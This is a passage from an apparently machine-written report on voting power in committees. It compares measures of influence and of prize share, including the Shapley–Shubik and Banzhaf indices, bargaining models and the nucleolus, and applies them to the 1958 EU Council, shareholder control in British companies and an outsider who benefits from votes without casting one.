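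*Legislative Bargaining Under Weighted Voting* (Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere, 2001) applies this model to members with different numbers of votes. Suppose a member with one vote must be paid 2 for her support, and a member with two votes must be paid 5. No proposer will choose the two-vote member, because two one-vote members supply the same votes for 4. She has to accept less, until every vote has the same price and members' expected shares of the prize are proportional to their votes. The large investor with 400 of the 1,000 shares would then expect 40 per cent of a prize, compared with two thirds on the Shapley–Shubik index.

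The number of votes here isn't always the number in the treaty. The right weights are the smallest whole numbers that describe the rule, such as 1, 1 and 1 for Napel's council. For the 1958 Council they are 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, with a quota of 6. Call the price of a vote *t*, as a fraction of the prize. The five larger states have 8 votes between them, so their expected shares add up to 8*t*. Luxembourg's vote is worthless, but if every state has an equal chance of proposing, Luxembourg proposes one time in six. It then buys six votes and keeps 1 − 6*t*. All the shares must add up to 1:

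8*t* + (1 − 6*t*)/6 = 1

So *t* is 5/42. France can expect 10/42, Belgium 5/42 and Luxembourg 2/42. Luxembourg gets its share only by proposing, since no other proposer ever needs its vote.

Small members whose votes aren't worthless can also get more than their proportional share. If everyone proposes equally often, a member with very few votes may get more than that share from its turns as proposer, even if no other proposer ever includes it. Snyder and colleagues find that this happens when the quota is low and the votes are very unequal. If members propose in proportion to their votes, the model again has an equilibrium with proportional shares. Their proof covers an idealised legislature with infinitely many members, but they also computed the shares for a class of small bodies with four to six voters and found the same pattern.

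They present their result as a challenge to power indices in general, citing the change in Luxembourg's position in 1973. Its share of the votes fell from 1/17 to 2/58, yet its Banzhaf index rose from 0 to 0.016. In their model, its expected share of the prize falls from 0.048 to 0.035. This is a fair objection to using the Banzhaf index to predict who gets the money. But the index's rise makes sense as a measure of influence, because Luxembourg could never change a result before 1973 and sometimes could afterwards.

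### The right to propose

Luxembourg can earn money without a useful vote, so a member's share need not come from voting. In *Proposal Rights and Political Power*, Kalandrakis (2004) proves that the chance to propose can completely outweigh voting in determining shares. For any voting rule and any division of the prize, there is a way to assign the chances of proposing so that the members' expected shares match that division.

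His most striking example is a dictator, whose vote is both necessary and sufficient to pass a proposal. The votes of the two other players don't matter. £1 in the next round is worth 75p now to the dictator and 25p to each of the others. Suppose the prize is £9 million and the dictator gets to propose only about 3 per cent of the time. She can expect £1 million, and each of the others £4 million. When one of them proposes, he offers her £750,000 and keeps the rest. She accepts, because the £1 million she can expect if she waits for the next round is worth £750,000 to her now.

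Votes still matter. If the chances of proposing are fixed, changing the voting rule will usually change the shares. But it can't produce every possible division, as changing the chances of proposing can. An estimate of prize share is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who makes the proposals, and a voting rule alone rarely specifies this. Kalandrakis notes that the presidency of the EU Council rotated equally between large and small countries, although their votes were unequal. He also restricts players to simple strategies that ignore the past. Without that restriction, patient players in a large enough body could sustain any division, even with fixed rights to propose.

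An expected share from such a model may not be power in any ordinary sense. *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games* (Görlach and Motz, 2024) describes two people who have to divide a cake. With probability 0.9, the first person gets all of it and the game ends. Otherwise the second proposes a division, and if the first refuses, neither gets anything. The second will ask for the whole cake, and the first will have nothing to gain by refusing, so her expected share is 0.9 of the cake. Yet the outcome would be the same if she wanted the second person to have all of it.

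Görlach and Motz propose to measure a player's power by how much the outcome changes when we replace that player's preferences with another player's. On this measure the first player has a power of zero. They also find conditions under which the measure agrees with the expected share, so the usual practice of equating the two is sometimes right, but it needs checking, especially where a player's share comes from a lottery.

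### A defence of the Shapley–Shubik index

Laruelle and Valenciano give the Shapley–Shubik index a basis in bargaining, which it had lacked. In their model, a committee looks for an agreement that every member accepts, although a winning coalition would be enough to enforce one. The voting rule matters because a member needs the support of a winning coalition to make a proposal. If anyone rejects the proposal, the talks either collapse, leaving everyone with nothing, or continue with a new proposer.

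Let *r* be the probability that the talks continue, *pⱼ* the probability that member *j* is the next proposer, and *xⱼ* the smallest share she would accept. If *yⱼ* is what she keeps when she proposes, then in equilibrium:

yⱼ − xⱼ = xⱼ × (1 − r) / (r × pⱼ)

The left side is the bonus for proposing. When the prize is money, the bonus is what remains after every member, including the proposer, has received the least she would accept, so it is the same whoever proposes. The right side must then also be the same for everyone, so each member's *xⱼ* is proportional to her chance of proposing. As the risk of collapse shrinks to zero, the bonus disappears and each member's share becomes equal to that chance.

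So if members' chances of proposing equal their Shapley–Shubik indices, their shares do too. Other methods of choosing the proposer lead to other indices. Laruelle and Valenciano claim only "a sort of 'focal' appeal" for the method that gives the Shapley–Shubik index, because it is simple. This limited claim seems right, since they show that the index is a possible result of bargaining, but someone who doubts that members propose with those frequencies has no reason to expect those shares.

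The other limitation is that everyone on this committee must agree. Montero makes a similar complaint about several earlier attempts to derive the Shapley value from bargaining. She finds it odd to justify a measure of power under majority rule with a model in which the majority can't act alone. Still, some committees negotiate until everyone accepts, and for them such a model is more plausible than one in which a bare majority takes everything.

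### The nucleolus as a list of prices

Montero's own candidate is the nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969. Under any proposed division of the prize, each winning coalition has a complaint, equal to the whole prize minus its members' combined share. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.

In the 1958 Council, the smallest coalitions that can win are the three large states together, or any two of them with Belgium and the Netherlands. If each large state gets *a* and each small one gets *b*, the first kind of coalition gets 3*a* in total and the second gets 2*a* + 2*b*. The larger of the two complaints is smallest when they are equal, which requires *a* = 2*b*. Since the shares add up to 1, each large state gets 1/4, Belgium and the Netherlands get 1/8 each, and Luxembourg gets 0.

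Montero interprets these shares as the prices members charge to join a coalition. At these prices, both kinds of coalition cost 3/4 of the prize, so proposers have no reason to prefer either. If members charged their Shapley–Shubik shares instead, the three large states would cost 42/60 of the prize, while two large states with Belgium and the Netherlands would cost 46/60. Proposers who can choose would therefore always pick the three large states, and Belgium would have to lower its price to be included.

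She also shows that in the Baron–Ferejohn model, if each member's probability of proposing equals their share under the nucleolus, their expected share equals it too. Other probabilities often lead to the same expected shares. For example, when four voters have 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes and need 3 to win, the nucleolus gives the largest voter 2/5. That voter's expected share is 2/5 whenever they propose at most half the time. To expect 1/2, the share the Shapley–Shubik index gives them, they would have to propose exactly three-fifths of the time.

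The drawback is that the nucleolus can give a voter nothing even though the others sometimes need him. If four voters have 3, 2, 2 and 1 votes and need 5 to win, the first three get a third each and the last gets nothing. Yet the two voters with 2 votes need him to win without the largest voter. Montero admits that this looks wrong for a measure of power, though it makes sense for a price, since a sale can take place at a price of zero. The problem cannot arise in weighted voting where one side or the other always wins, and she considers her case strongest there.

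### Who shares with whom, and how equally

John Deegan and Edward Packel made simpler assumptions in 1978. Only minimal winning coalitions form, each is equally likely, and the members divide the prize equally. The 1958 Council has four such coalitions. France would get a third of the prize in one of them and a quarter in two others, for an average of 5/24. Belgium would get a quarter in three of the four, for an average of 3/16. The gap between them becomes very small because a large state gets no more than a small one when they're in the same coalition. It's hard to see why a large state would agree to that when it could look for partners who would accept a smaller share.

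In 2016, Felsenthal proposed a variation in which only the winning coalitions with the fewest members form. In the 1958 Council, the only such coalition is France, Germany and Italy. Each gets a third of the prize, and Belgium gets nothing, even though its vote is sometimes decisive. The table compares the results for the 1958 Council, with the Banzhaf index for reference.

| Estimate | Each large state | Belgium or the Netherlands | Luxembourg |
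|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.233 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Equal chances of proposing (Snyder and colleagues) | 0.238 | 0.119 | 0.048 |
| Nucleolus | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Deegan–Packel index | 0.208 | 0.188 | 0 |
| Felsenthal's index | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf index (relative influence) | 0.238 | 0.143 | 0 |

Felsenthal accepted the zero for Belgium because he found that seven existing indices, including Shapley–Shubik and Deegan–Packel, each violated at least one of the conditions that he and Machover thought any measure of prize share should satisfy. For example, a voter who can block every bill should get at least as much as each member of the smallest winning coalition would get if they split the prize equally. A voter shouldn't gain by giving votes to a colleague. And adding a member with a veto shouldn't change the old members' relative shares, because they all need the newcomer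 equally.

The Shapley–Shubik index violates the condition about new vetoes, and in some cases it reverses the order of two old members. It can also give a voter a smaller share after she gains a veto. Montero describes five voters with 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1 votes. If the quota rises from 6 to 8, the first voter can block everything, but her share falls from 0.60 to 0.55, while the second voter's share triples from 0.10 to 0.30. Few people in the first voter's place would expect to do worse after acquiring a veto, though perhaps the second voter gains so much that the first really does have to give something up.

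Felsenthal's index satisfies all the conditions on his list, but so do other indices. When nobody has a veto, one of them divides the prize equally among all voters who aren't dummies, which gives Belgium a fifth. Any weighted average of this index and Felsenthal's also satisfies the conditions, so the conditions don't determine Belgium's share, which could be anything between nothing and a fifth of the prize.

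Adding more conditions could narrow the range, but the conditions may contradict one another. Felsenthal and Machover saw this danger in Shapley's method, which works only if no equally reasonable condition conflicts with the ones he chose. Such a conflict exists for voting rules. Only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies these four conditions: the shares add up to 1, interchangeable voters get the same share, dummies get nothing, and Dubey's transfer condition holds. But it violates a fifth, the condition about new vetoes, so no index can satisfy all five. Giving up transfer, the least natural of the five, removes the contradiction, but the remaining conditions no longer single out the Shapley–Shubik index.

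Their doubt seems partly justified, because the voting rule alone doesn't determine a single correct value for a voter's share of the prize. The share is definite once we know who proposes, whether everyone must agree, and what happens if the talks fail. Anyone who needs a figure should settle those questions first and then choose the model that fits. If they can't be settled, it is more honest to report a range than a single index.

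### Evidence from cabinets, budgets and the laboratory

Coalition governments are the most obvious test, because the parties divide a fixed number of cabinet posts. Snyder and colleagues cite studies by Eric Browne and Mark Franklin in 1973 and by Browne and John Frendreis in 1980, which found that a party's share of the posts rises in a straight line with its share of the seats. Political scientists call this Gamson's law, after the sociologist William Gamson, who argued in 1961 that partners would expect rewards in proportion to what they contribute. Power indices generally don't rise in a straight line with seat share, so the finding seems to count against them.

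But these studies look at how the parties in a government divide the posts, while prize share is what a party can expect before anyone knows who will govern. Suppose a parliament has one party with 3 seats and four parties with 1 each, and a government needs 4. This is one of the cases in which Snyder and colleagues find a large difference between their model and the indices. The large party's expected share is 3/7 in their model and 3/5 on the Shapley–Shubik index. Now suppose that whenever the large party governs, it does so with one small party and takes three quarters of the posts, as Gamson's law predicts. Its average share is then 3/7 if it governs four times out of seven, and 3/5 if it governs four times out of five. The division of posts within governments is the same in both cases, so a test also has to record how often each party governs.

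The cabinet studies also don't fit the Baron–Ferejohn model well. In the model, a small party that proposes to the large one in this parliament keeps 4/7 of the posts, although it brings only a quarter of the government's seats. Proportional division would not give it such a bonus. Snyder and colleagues say, however, that these studies aren't direct tests of their model. The studies fit better with Montero's second reading of the nucleolus, in which no member gains an advantage by proposing and the partners divide the prize in proportion to their prices.

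Snyder and colleagues cite several studies of public spending that find a roughly linear relation between voting weight and money received, including one by Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien in 1985 and one by Jonathan Rodden in 2001. But voting weights often depend on size. If large countries have more votes and also more farmers, roads and poor regions, money allocated by need will also appear to be allocated by votes.

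The chat-room experiment in *Standard Voting Power Indices Work* avoided that problem because the experimenters assigned the votes. Raw votes were a poor guide to power there, which counts against the idea that money is divided in proportion to votes. It doesn't necessarily count against Snyder and colleagues, who use the simplest weights that describe the voting rule. A fair comparison between the indices and those weights would need a rule for which the two give clearly different shares.

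Luxembourg's receipts before and after 1973, when it stopped being a dummy, are a good place to look for such a difference in real budgets. Its Shapley–Shubik index rose from zero, while the model with equal chances of proposing predicts that its share fell. Luxembourg's size and needs hardly changed from one year to the next, so a change in its receipts would be easier to attribute to the new rule than a difference between its receipts and France's. This evidence would still not be decisive, because governments that prefer consensus may have paid for Luxembourg's agreement even when they did not need its vote.

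## How to decide which notion fits a decision

When measuring power in a committee, it is better to start from the decision than to pick one index and apply it to everything the committee does, as people often do. The same council may set a speed limit and share out a grant, and a member's power over the two can be quite different. Laruelle and Valenciano argue for something similar in *Voting power: notes for a revision of the paradigm*. They think researchers got into trouble by starting from the word "power" and applying it to referendums, parliaments and shareholders' meetings alike, and they propose starting from a clear model of one kind of vote.

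### Questions to ask about the decision

The choice depends on whether the winners can exclude the losers from what the vote decides. A speed limit binds the members who voted against it as much as those who voted for it, so the winners have nothing to divide, and influence is the notion that fits. The winners of a vote on a grant may be able to keep all of it, in which case share of the prize fits. The two cases are easy to confuse when money is involved. If shareholders vote to raise the dividend, a lot of money changes hands, but every share earns the same amount however its owner voted, so influence is again the notion that fits.

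If the winners can divide something, the next question is whether anyone can change the proposal to win votes. Laruelle and Valenciano distinguish two kinds of committee. A "take-it-or-leave-it" committee votes on a series of independent proposals from an outside body, and can only accept or reject them. A "bargaining" committee can adjust a proposal, and its members look for a version that all of them accept. Suppose a ministry sends the flood council a bill that already names the contractors. The £9 million is still there, but a member can't ask for part of it in return for her vote, because the council can't change the bill. She can only influence whether it passes. If the council drafts the bill itself, she can hold out for a contract.

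These two kinds of committee don't match the two notions of power exactly. Members who can't amend a bill may still compensate one another outside it, for instance by supporting a different bill. Members who can amend it may have no money to divide, and instead trade the height of the barrier for its route. Laruelle and Valenciano's model of bargaining covers this case because it describes each issue by all the combinations of gains that the members could agree on. A fixed sum of money is the simplest example. When a concession is worth more to the member who receives it than the others lose by making it, the total gain isn't fixed, and a share of the prize is at best a rough measure of power.

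For a committee that can only accept or reject, Laruelle and Valenciano would make success the central question instead of influence, because members want the right result and don't much care whose vote produced it. That seems a fair description of what members want, but someone who hopes to change the results by persuading a member needs to know her influence. A member who always agrees with the majority gets every result she wants, yet persuading her would not change those results.

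Members who bargain must also be able to rely on one another's promises. Nobody can check a promise when voting is secret, as Machover argued, but an open vote isn't always enough. Suppose one member votes for the barrier today because another has promised to vote for her road next year. She will see whether he keeps his word, but by then she will have already voted, and a court is unlikely to help her. They can avoid the problem by putting both projects in one bill, so that each gets their project when the bill passes. A prize-share figure is therefore more believable when each member's reward is part of the proposal than when it depends on trust between people who may not meet again.

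If the members of a committee regularly abstain, they are probably not dividing a prize. A member who is bargaining over money has little reason to abstain, since she can trade her vote for a share. Felsenthal and Machover point out that the game-theoretic approach does not allow for abstention as a rational choice, although permanent members of the UN Security Council often abstain.

It makes sense to estimate prize shares when the winners can keep the prize, change the proposal, and rely on promises. If any of these conditions is missing, influence is the safer choice. Felsenthal and Machover doubt that any index of prize share is consistent, but members who divide money do end up with shares of it, and in that case a rough estimate of the shares is more useful than an exact measure of influence.

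### One investor against thousands

The choice of notion can greatly change the result. Suppose one investor holds 20 per cent of a company, a very large number of people hold the rest in tiny lots, and votes are decided by simple majority.

The investor is decisive when the small shareholders' yes votes make up between 30 and 50 per cent of all votes, which is 37.5 to 62.5 per cent of the small shareholders' own votes. Below that range, a proposal fails even if he supports it, and above it, a proposal passes even if he opposes it. Both indices depend on how likely the yes votes are to fall in that range.

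The Penrose measure assumes that each small shareholder votes by tossing a coin. If there are ten of them, the investor is decisive when four, five or six vote yes, which happens in 672 of 1,024 cases, so his ψ is 0.66. With a hundred small shareholders it is 0.99. However many there are, the investor is decisive when the fraction voting yes is within 12.5 percentage points of one half. The standard deviation of that fraction is 1/(2√*m*) for *m* small shareholders, which is 5 percentage points for a hundred of them and half a point for ten thousand, so ψ tends to 1 as *m* grows.

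In the random queue behind the Shapley–Shubik index, any fraction of the small shareholders is equally likely to be ahead of the investor, and he is the pivot if that fraction is between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent. This has a probability of 0.25. For an investor who holds a fraction *w* of the votes, with *w* below one half, the range runs from (½ − *w*)/(1 − *w*) to ½/(1 − *w*), and its length is the index:

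φ = *w* / (1 − *w*)

An investor who wants to know whether he can replace the board will look at the measure of influence over outcomes, which shows that he has almost complete control. If he wants to know what share of a prize he could expect, the usual estimate is a quarter.

We should treat the first figure with some caution, because it hardly depends on the 20 per cent. An investor with 1 per cent of the votes among a million small shareholders also has a ψ of almost exactly 1, though nobody would say he controls the company. He is decisive unless the fraction of them voting yes differs from one half by more than about half a percentage point, which is ten standard deviations. The figure is so high because the coin-flip model makes the small shareholders' votes cancel out almost perfectly, which real electorates don't do.

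In 1979, Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley used the same cancelling to work out a shortcut for companies with several large shareholders. Under simple majority, we can ignore the small shareholders and calculate influence as if the large ones decided by a majority of their own votes. If there are two large shareholders, the larger has all the influence, even if he is ahead by a single share. If there are three and any two can outvote the other, all three have the same influence.

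### Leech's study of British companies

Leech, in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, tested both indices against what experts believed about who controls companies. He used 444 large British companies without a majority owner and listed every shareholding above 0.25 per cent in 1985 or 1986. These lists typically covered about two thirds of a company's shares, so he calculated each index twice, once as if the remaining shares were held in blocks of 0.25 per cent and once as if they were spread among countless very small shareholders.

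Leech relied on judgments of how many votes are enough to control a company, rather than on records of votes at annual meetings, because powerful shareholders usually put pressure on managers in private and many fund managers avoided voting. In their 1932 study of large American corporations, Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means put the threshold at about 20 per cent, based on contests for shareholders' votes and the knowledge of Wall Street brokers. The London Stock Exchange's listing rules put it at 30 per cent. Leech concluded that the largest shareholder's index should be close to 1 almost always for a holding above 30 per cent, often between 20 and 30, sometimes between 15 and 20, and virtually never below 15. The index should also respond to the size of the second-largest holding.

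The table gives the largest shareholder's index in six of the companies. The Shapley–Shubik figures assume small blocks, but they hardly change under the other assumption.

| Company | Largest holding | Second-largest | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf (rest in small blocks) | Banzhaf (rest in tiny holdings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berisford | 5.8% | 2.0% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 0.28 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
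| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Ropner | 41.0% | 6.0% | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Sun Life and Liberty show the difference best. Their largest shareholders had almost the same number of votes, but the one at Liberty faced a rival of equal size. The rival barely changes the largest shareholder's Shapley–Shubik index, but lowers its Banzhaf index from nearly 1 to about a fifth. In the whole sample, 19 companies had a shareholder with more than 40 per cent. That shareholder's Banzhaf index was above 0.95 in 18 of them, while the Shapley–Shubik index was above 0.9 in only three or four. Leech rejected the Shapley–Shubik index as an empirical measure of shareholders' power, and found no reason to reject the Banzhaf index.

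The Banzhaf index doesn't meet Leech's criteria as well as this conclusion suggests. The largest shareholder's index was above 0.95 in 11 or 14 of the 30 companies where he had between 30 and 40 per cent of the shares, and in 4 or 10 of the 85 where he had between 20 and 30 per cent, depending on the assumption about the remaining shares. These frequencies fall short of the "almost always" and "often" in the criteria. Some of these shareholders faced large rivals, so their index ought to be lower. Leech also used relative figures (β), which can understate influence here. Under simple majority, leaving ties aside, the ψ values of all shareholders add up to at least 1, so a shareholder's ψ is never lower than his β and may be much higher.

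His results also don't show that shareholders vote independently. If half of the small shareholders stay away from the meeting, the investor with 20 per cent of the shares casts a third of the votes, and the Shapley–Shubik formula gives him 0.5 instead of 0.25. If three quarters stay away, he casts half the votes and the formula gives 1. Berle and Means defined working control partly by the ability to collect other owners' votes. Their 20 per cent threshold may therefore reflect absent shareholders and votes collected from other owners, rather than the cancelling that makes ψ so high.

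The Shapley–Shubik index failed Leech's test of influence, but his results don't show how well it estimates a share of a prize. All of his criteria concern control over a company's decisions, so he tested both indices as measures of influence. He says the approach can't apply to a vote on how to divide the profits, since it might lead to the absurd conclusion that a large minority shareholder can take everything from the majority. He assumes that good corporate governance prevents powerful shareholders from taking the profits for themselves.

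### The prize inside a company

Where governance is weaker, the same company can offer a prize as well. Economists use the term "private benefits of control" for what a controlling shareholder gets from a company and other shareholders don't. For example, he might give a supply contract to another firm he owns or a well-paid job to his cousin. Unlike a dividend, these benefits go only to the people who control the votes, who can divide them as they like.

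The price of a large block of shares helps estimate what private benefits are worth. Ordinary shares give their buyer future dividends, but a controlling block also brings the private benefits, so its buyer should be willing to pay extra. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and an investor sells 20 million of them for £1.30 each. Once the sale is public, the other shares trade at £1. The buyer has paid £6 million more than 20 million ordinary shares would cost, which suggests that control is worth about £6 million to him, or 6 per cent of the company's market value. The calculation uses the share price after the news because that price already includes any improvement the market expects from the new owner, which benefits every shareholder.

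A premium like this is a rough measure. A buyer who bargains hard will pay less than control is worth to him, and an overconfident one will pay more. The blocks that come up for sale may also differ from those that owners keep.

The premium is also a sum of money, and we can turn it into a prize share only if we know how large the whole prize is. If we took the Shapley–Shubik figure of 0.25 literally, a premium of £6 million would mean that the private benefits were worth £24 million and that the small shareholders received the other £18 million. This is hard to believe, because the index assumes that the small shareholders can bargain for part of the prize, and thousands of scattered people can't negotiate with the investor or with one another. If they can't bargain, an investor who controls the votes can keep whatever the law doesn't stop him from taking, and his prize share is close to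 1, like his influence.

A fairer test of the Shapley–Shubik index would compare the premiums for blocks like the largest ones at Sun Life and Liberty. The index predicts almost the same share of the prize for both, 0.28 at Sun Life and 0.25 at Liberty. If control brings the whole prize, Sun Life's block should fetch a much higher premium, because neither of Liberty's two largest shareholders controlled the company alone. The companies would have to be similar in other ways, especially in how much a controlling shareholder could take.

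### Can one formula measure both?

Turnovec and colleagues object to pairing each index with one notion of power, as this report has done so far. They argue that Felsenthal and Machover assign the Shapley–Shubik index to prize share because it came out of game theory, and that a formula's origin doesn't determine what it measures. The Banzhaf index can also serve as the value of a cooperative game, since it differs from the Shapley value only in how it weights groups of different sizes. So if the Shapley–Shubik index is a rule for dividing a prize, the Banzhaf index might be one too.

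The Shapley–Shubik index, φ, also has an interpretation that doesn't involve dividing a prize. If a committee's members are ordered from most to least keen on a bill, and whenever a member votes yes everyone keener does too, the pivot always votes the same way as the final result. If all orders are equally likely, φ is a member's probability of being the pivot.

Machover had already called it "just a mistake" to think that the Banzhaf index estimates payoffs. In his view, a formula measures something only if a convincing model or set of axioms connects it to an ordinary idea of power and it behaves as that idea requires. The Banzhaf index, β, doesn't behave like a share of a prize. If it were one, the member in Turnovec and colleagues' own example would get a larger share by never using one of her six votes. Her φ drops from 0.55 to 0.50, as we would expect.

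The reading based on keenness has a different problem, because its pivot needn't be decisive. If all three members of the flood council vote yes, the middle one in order of keenness is the pivot, but the bill would pass without her. So on this reading, φ isn't the probability that a member could change the result.

Straffin's derivation does, which makes it a stronger objection. It assumes that all the small shareholders have the same probability *p* of voting yes, and that every value of *p* is equally likely. If there are thousands of them, the fraction voting yes will be almost exactly *p*. The investor with 20 per cent is then decisive when *p* is between 0.375 and 0.625, which has a probability of 0.25. This equals the Shapley–Shubik figure, which therefore does measure the investor's influence if the small shareholders vote in this way.

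Machover accepts that such a figure measures influence, but because the voters behave like clones, he counts it as a posteriori influence, which depends on how voters actually behave. This seems a good answer for someone designing a voting rule. It is less useful to an investor deciding whether to pay for a campaign to replace the board, because he wants to know how these particular shareholders will vote. They read the same news and the same advice, so their votes will probably be correlated, though perhaps not in the way Straffin assumes. The gap between 0.25 and 1 shows how much the measured influence depends on how they vote.

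The objections refute the claim that each formula belongs to one notion, but the notions differ whichever formula is used. If a new law stopped the investor from taking private benefits, he would lose his prize but could still replace the board.

Readers can't tell from an index's name what it is supposed to measure. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods used to study corporate control and presents both indices as measures of decisiveness that differ in whether the order in which players join a coalition matters. A reader who finds a Shapley–Shubik figure in such work should treat it as an estimate of influence and check whether its assumptions about how shareholders vote are plausible.

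### How to report mixed decisions

Many decisions involve both a policy and a prize. The flood bill, for example, protects a town and awards £9 million in contracts, so we may want a single number that measures power over both.

In 1978 the geographer R. J. Johnston produced an index that mixes the two notions. He had first used Banzhaf's method, which gives a party a full point for every coalition it could bring down, however many others could do the same. The political scientist Michael Laver objected that three such parties would have to share the profits. Johnston replied, in effect, that they had different kinds of power in mind, but he then changed his index so that the parties shared a single point for each coalition. Felsenthal and Machover conclude that the result has no coherent justification. Their criticism seems right, because sharing a point makes sense only if there is a profit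 to share. If three members can each defeat a bill, each still has the full ability to defeat it. Yet Abeltino and colleagues describe Johnston's index as a "fairer assessment of individual influence", and some newer measures of corporate control build on it.

Reporting two results is clearer. If the flood council drafts its own bill, each member has an a priori ψ of 1/2 over whether the bill passes, and each can expect £3 million of the contracts. A note should state the assumptions about how members vote behind the first figure and about how they bargain behind the second. The two can't be added or averaged, since one is a probability and the other is a sum of money.

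The policy and the prize may also affect each other. Suppose the barrier would flood one member's field and cost her £2 million, while the other two don't mind either way. A colleague who wants her vote has to offer her more than £2 million, so the other two will usually prefer to deal with each other. She can then expect less than a third of the contracts, although the voting rule treats all three alike. If every member would vote the same way on a bill without contracts, the contracts don't affect whether it passes. If some would vote differently, ψ still describes the voting rule, but a forecast has to include both the money and what each member stands to gain or lose from the barrier.

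Some committees bargain over some proposals and can only accept or reject others. Laruelle and Valenciano intend their two kinds of committee as benchmarks for such cases. One way to use them is to sort a committee's past decisions by kind, then report influence for the accept-or-reject votes and prize shares for the bargaining. The number of decisions of each kind is a poor guide to its importance, because a committee may vote on eighty fixed proposals in a year and bargain only once, over the budget.

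A member's share of the votes should not replace either result, though it is still commonly used that way. In 2002, Leech noted that people often described the United States as having 18 per cent of the power in the International Monetary Fund because it had about 18 per cent of the votes. Important decisions there needed 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States could block any of them but could not pass one without the support of many other countries. The 18 per cent figure does not measure how often the United States' vote would change a result or what the country could demand in return for its consent.

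## People without a vote who gain without acting

Both the Penrose measure and the Shapley–Shubik index start from a list of voters, and anyone missing from the list gets no figure. Suppose we add the owner of the land behind the flood barrier as a fourth council member whose vote never counts. He is a dummy, like Luxembourg in 1958, so his ψ and his φ are both 0. The other members' figures stay the same, because each split of their votes now appears twice, once with the landowner in favour and once with him against. Neither calculation includes the rise in his land's value if the bill passes.

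The zeros follow from the definitions, so we can't learn anything about the landowner himself from them. Whether they describe his position fairly depends on how he gains. An outsider is a person or firm with a stake in a decision but no vote in it. Some outsiders do nothing and benefit from what the voters would have chosen anyway. Others change how people vote, by paying or persuading them. Still others control something the project needs, like the company whose AI systems would run the barrier's gates.

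If the landowner did nothing, his score of zero on both measures looks right. He hasn't changed the result, and the rise in the value of his land doesn't come out of the £9 million in contracts that the members divide. But it is hard to know that he did nothing, because someone who regularly gets what he wants may have influenced the results without anyone noticing.

### Success, luck and decisiveness

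Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote definitions from the political philosopher Brian Barry's 1980 essay "Is it Better to be Powerful or Lucky?" Barry defines luck as your chance of getting your way without trying, and decisiveness as how much that chance improves if you try. An actor has more power, in his sense, the more opposition he can overcome. If Mexico's interests are closer to those of the United States than Costa Rica's are, Mexico will like more of what Washington does, but by Barry's definitions that makes it luckier than Costa Rica, not more powerful.

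Success is the sum of luck and decisiveness. Of France's 42 successes in the 64 splits of the 1958 Council, 32 would have happened even if France had not voted, and its vote added the other 10. Machover points out that Barry's decisiveness is the measure Penrose had first proposed, half of ψ. Barry didn't realise this, and he dismissed the Banzhaf index as a "gimmick" because he took it for a measure of prize share.

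Laruelle and Valenciano instead call a voter lucky if the voter succeeds without being decisive, so France is lucky in 22 splits and decisive in 20. The two definitions differ on ten splits in which France votes no and the bill fails for want of its vote. France is decisive in those splits, but the bill would also have failed if France had stayed at home. An outsider is never decisive and has no vote to withhold, so if he has no other way to influence the voters, all his success is luck on either definition.

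### An outsider who beats the voters

Suppose the landowner has never spoken to the council's three members, but he and they care about the same things. On each bill, his wish matches each member's vote with probability 0.8, independently of the other two. Under simple majority he gets his way when at least two members vote as he would like:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

So the landowner gets the result he wants 89.6 per cent of the time. His influence is zero, since the members would have voted the same way if he didn't exist. Penrose's identity, ψ = 2*r* − 1, would give him an influence of 0.792, well above the 1/2 that each member has. It fails here because it assumes that people who can't change a result agree with it half the time.

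He also gets his way more often than the members do. If he is as likely to favour a bill as to oppose it, both of a member's colleagues vote against her 16 per cent of the time, so she gets her way 84 per cent of the time. A member who disagrees with the landowner is usually outvoted, because her colleagues usually agree with him. On a council of nine with the same probabilities, he would get his way 98 per cent of the time.

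The decision rule may also matter a lot to him, even though he has no power under it. Under unanimity, a bill he favours passes only 51.2 per cent of the time, while a bill he opposes fails 99.2 per cent of the time. If he favours half of all bills, his overall success drops to 75.2 per cent.

### What a person's position predicts

The figure of 0.792 is wrong as a measure of the landowner's influence, but it does measure something. Koster, Kurz and colleagues (2013), in *The Prediction Value*, propose to measure how much we learn about the result of a vote from one person's position. For a vote between yes and no, their definition comes to this:

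ξᵢ = P(bill passes, given that *i* supports it) − P(bill passes, given that *i* opposes it)

This is 0.896 − 0.104 = 0.792 for the landowner and 0.68 for each member. A journalist who could find out one person's view before the vote would therefore learn more about the likely outcome by asking the landowner, who has no vote, than by asking a council member.

If everyone votes by tossing a separate coin, the prediction value equals ψ. The two differ when votes are correlated, and Koster and colleagues use an example of Machover's to show why this matters. Five people vote by simple majority. They never split three to two, and the other 12 splits are equally likely. Nobody is ever decisive, so any measure that counts decisive votes gives all five voters zero power. The prediction value gives each of them 2/3, because a bill passes in five of the six splits in which a given person votes yes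 and in only one of the six in which that person votes no.

The probabilities can also come from records of real votes. Koster and colleagues collected 2,720 votes in the Dutch Parliament between 2008 and 2010, when eleven parties shared 150 seats and each normally voted as a block. Here are five of the parties:

| Party | Seats | ψ | Prediction value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA (Christian Democrats, in government) | 41 | 0.597 | 0.782 |
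| PvdA (Labour, in government) | 33 | 0.398 | 0.330 |
| SP (Socialists) | 25 | 0.306 | 0.217 |
| GL (Greens) | 7 | 0.089 | 0.468 |
| Verdonk | 1 | 0.013 | 0.217 |

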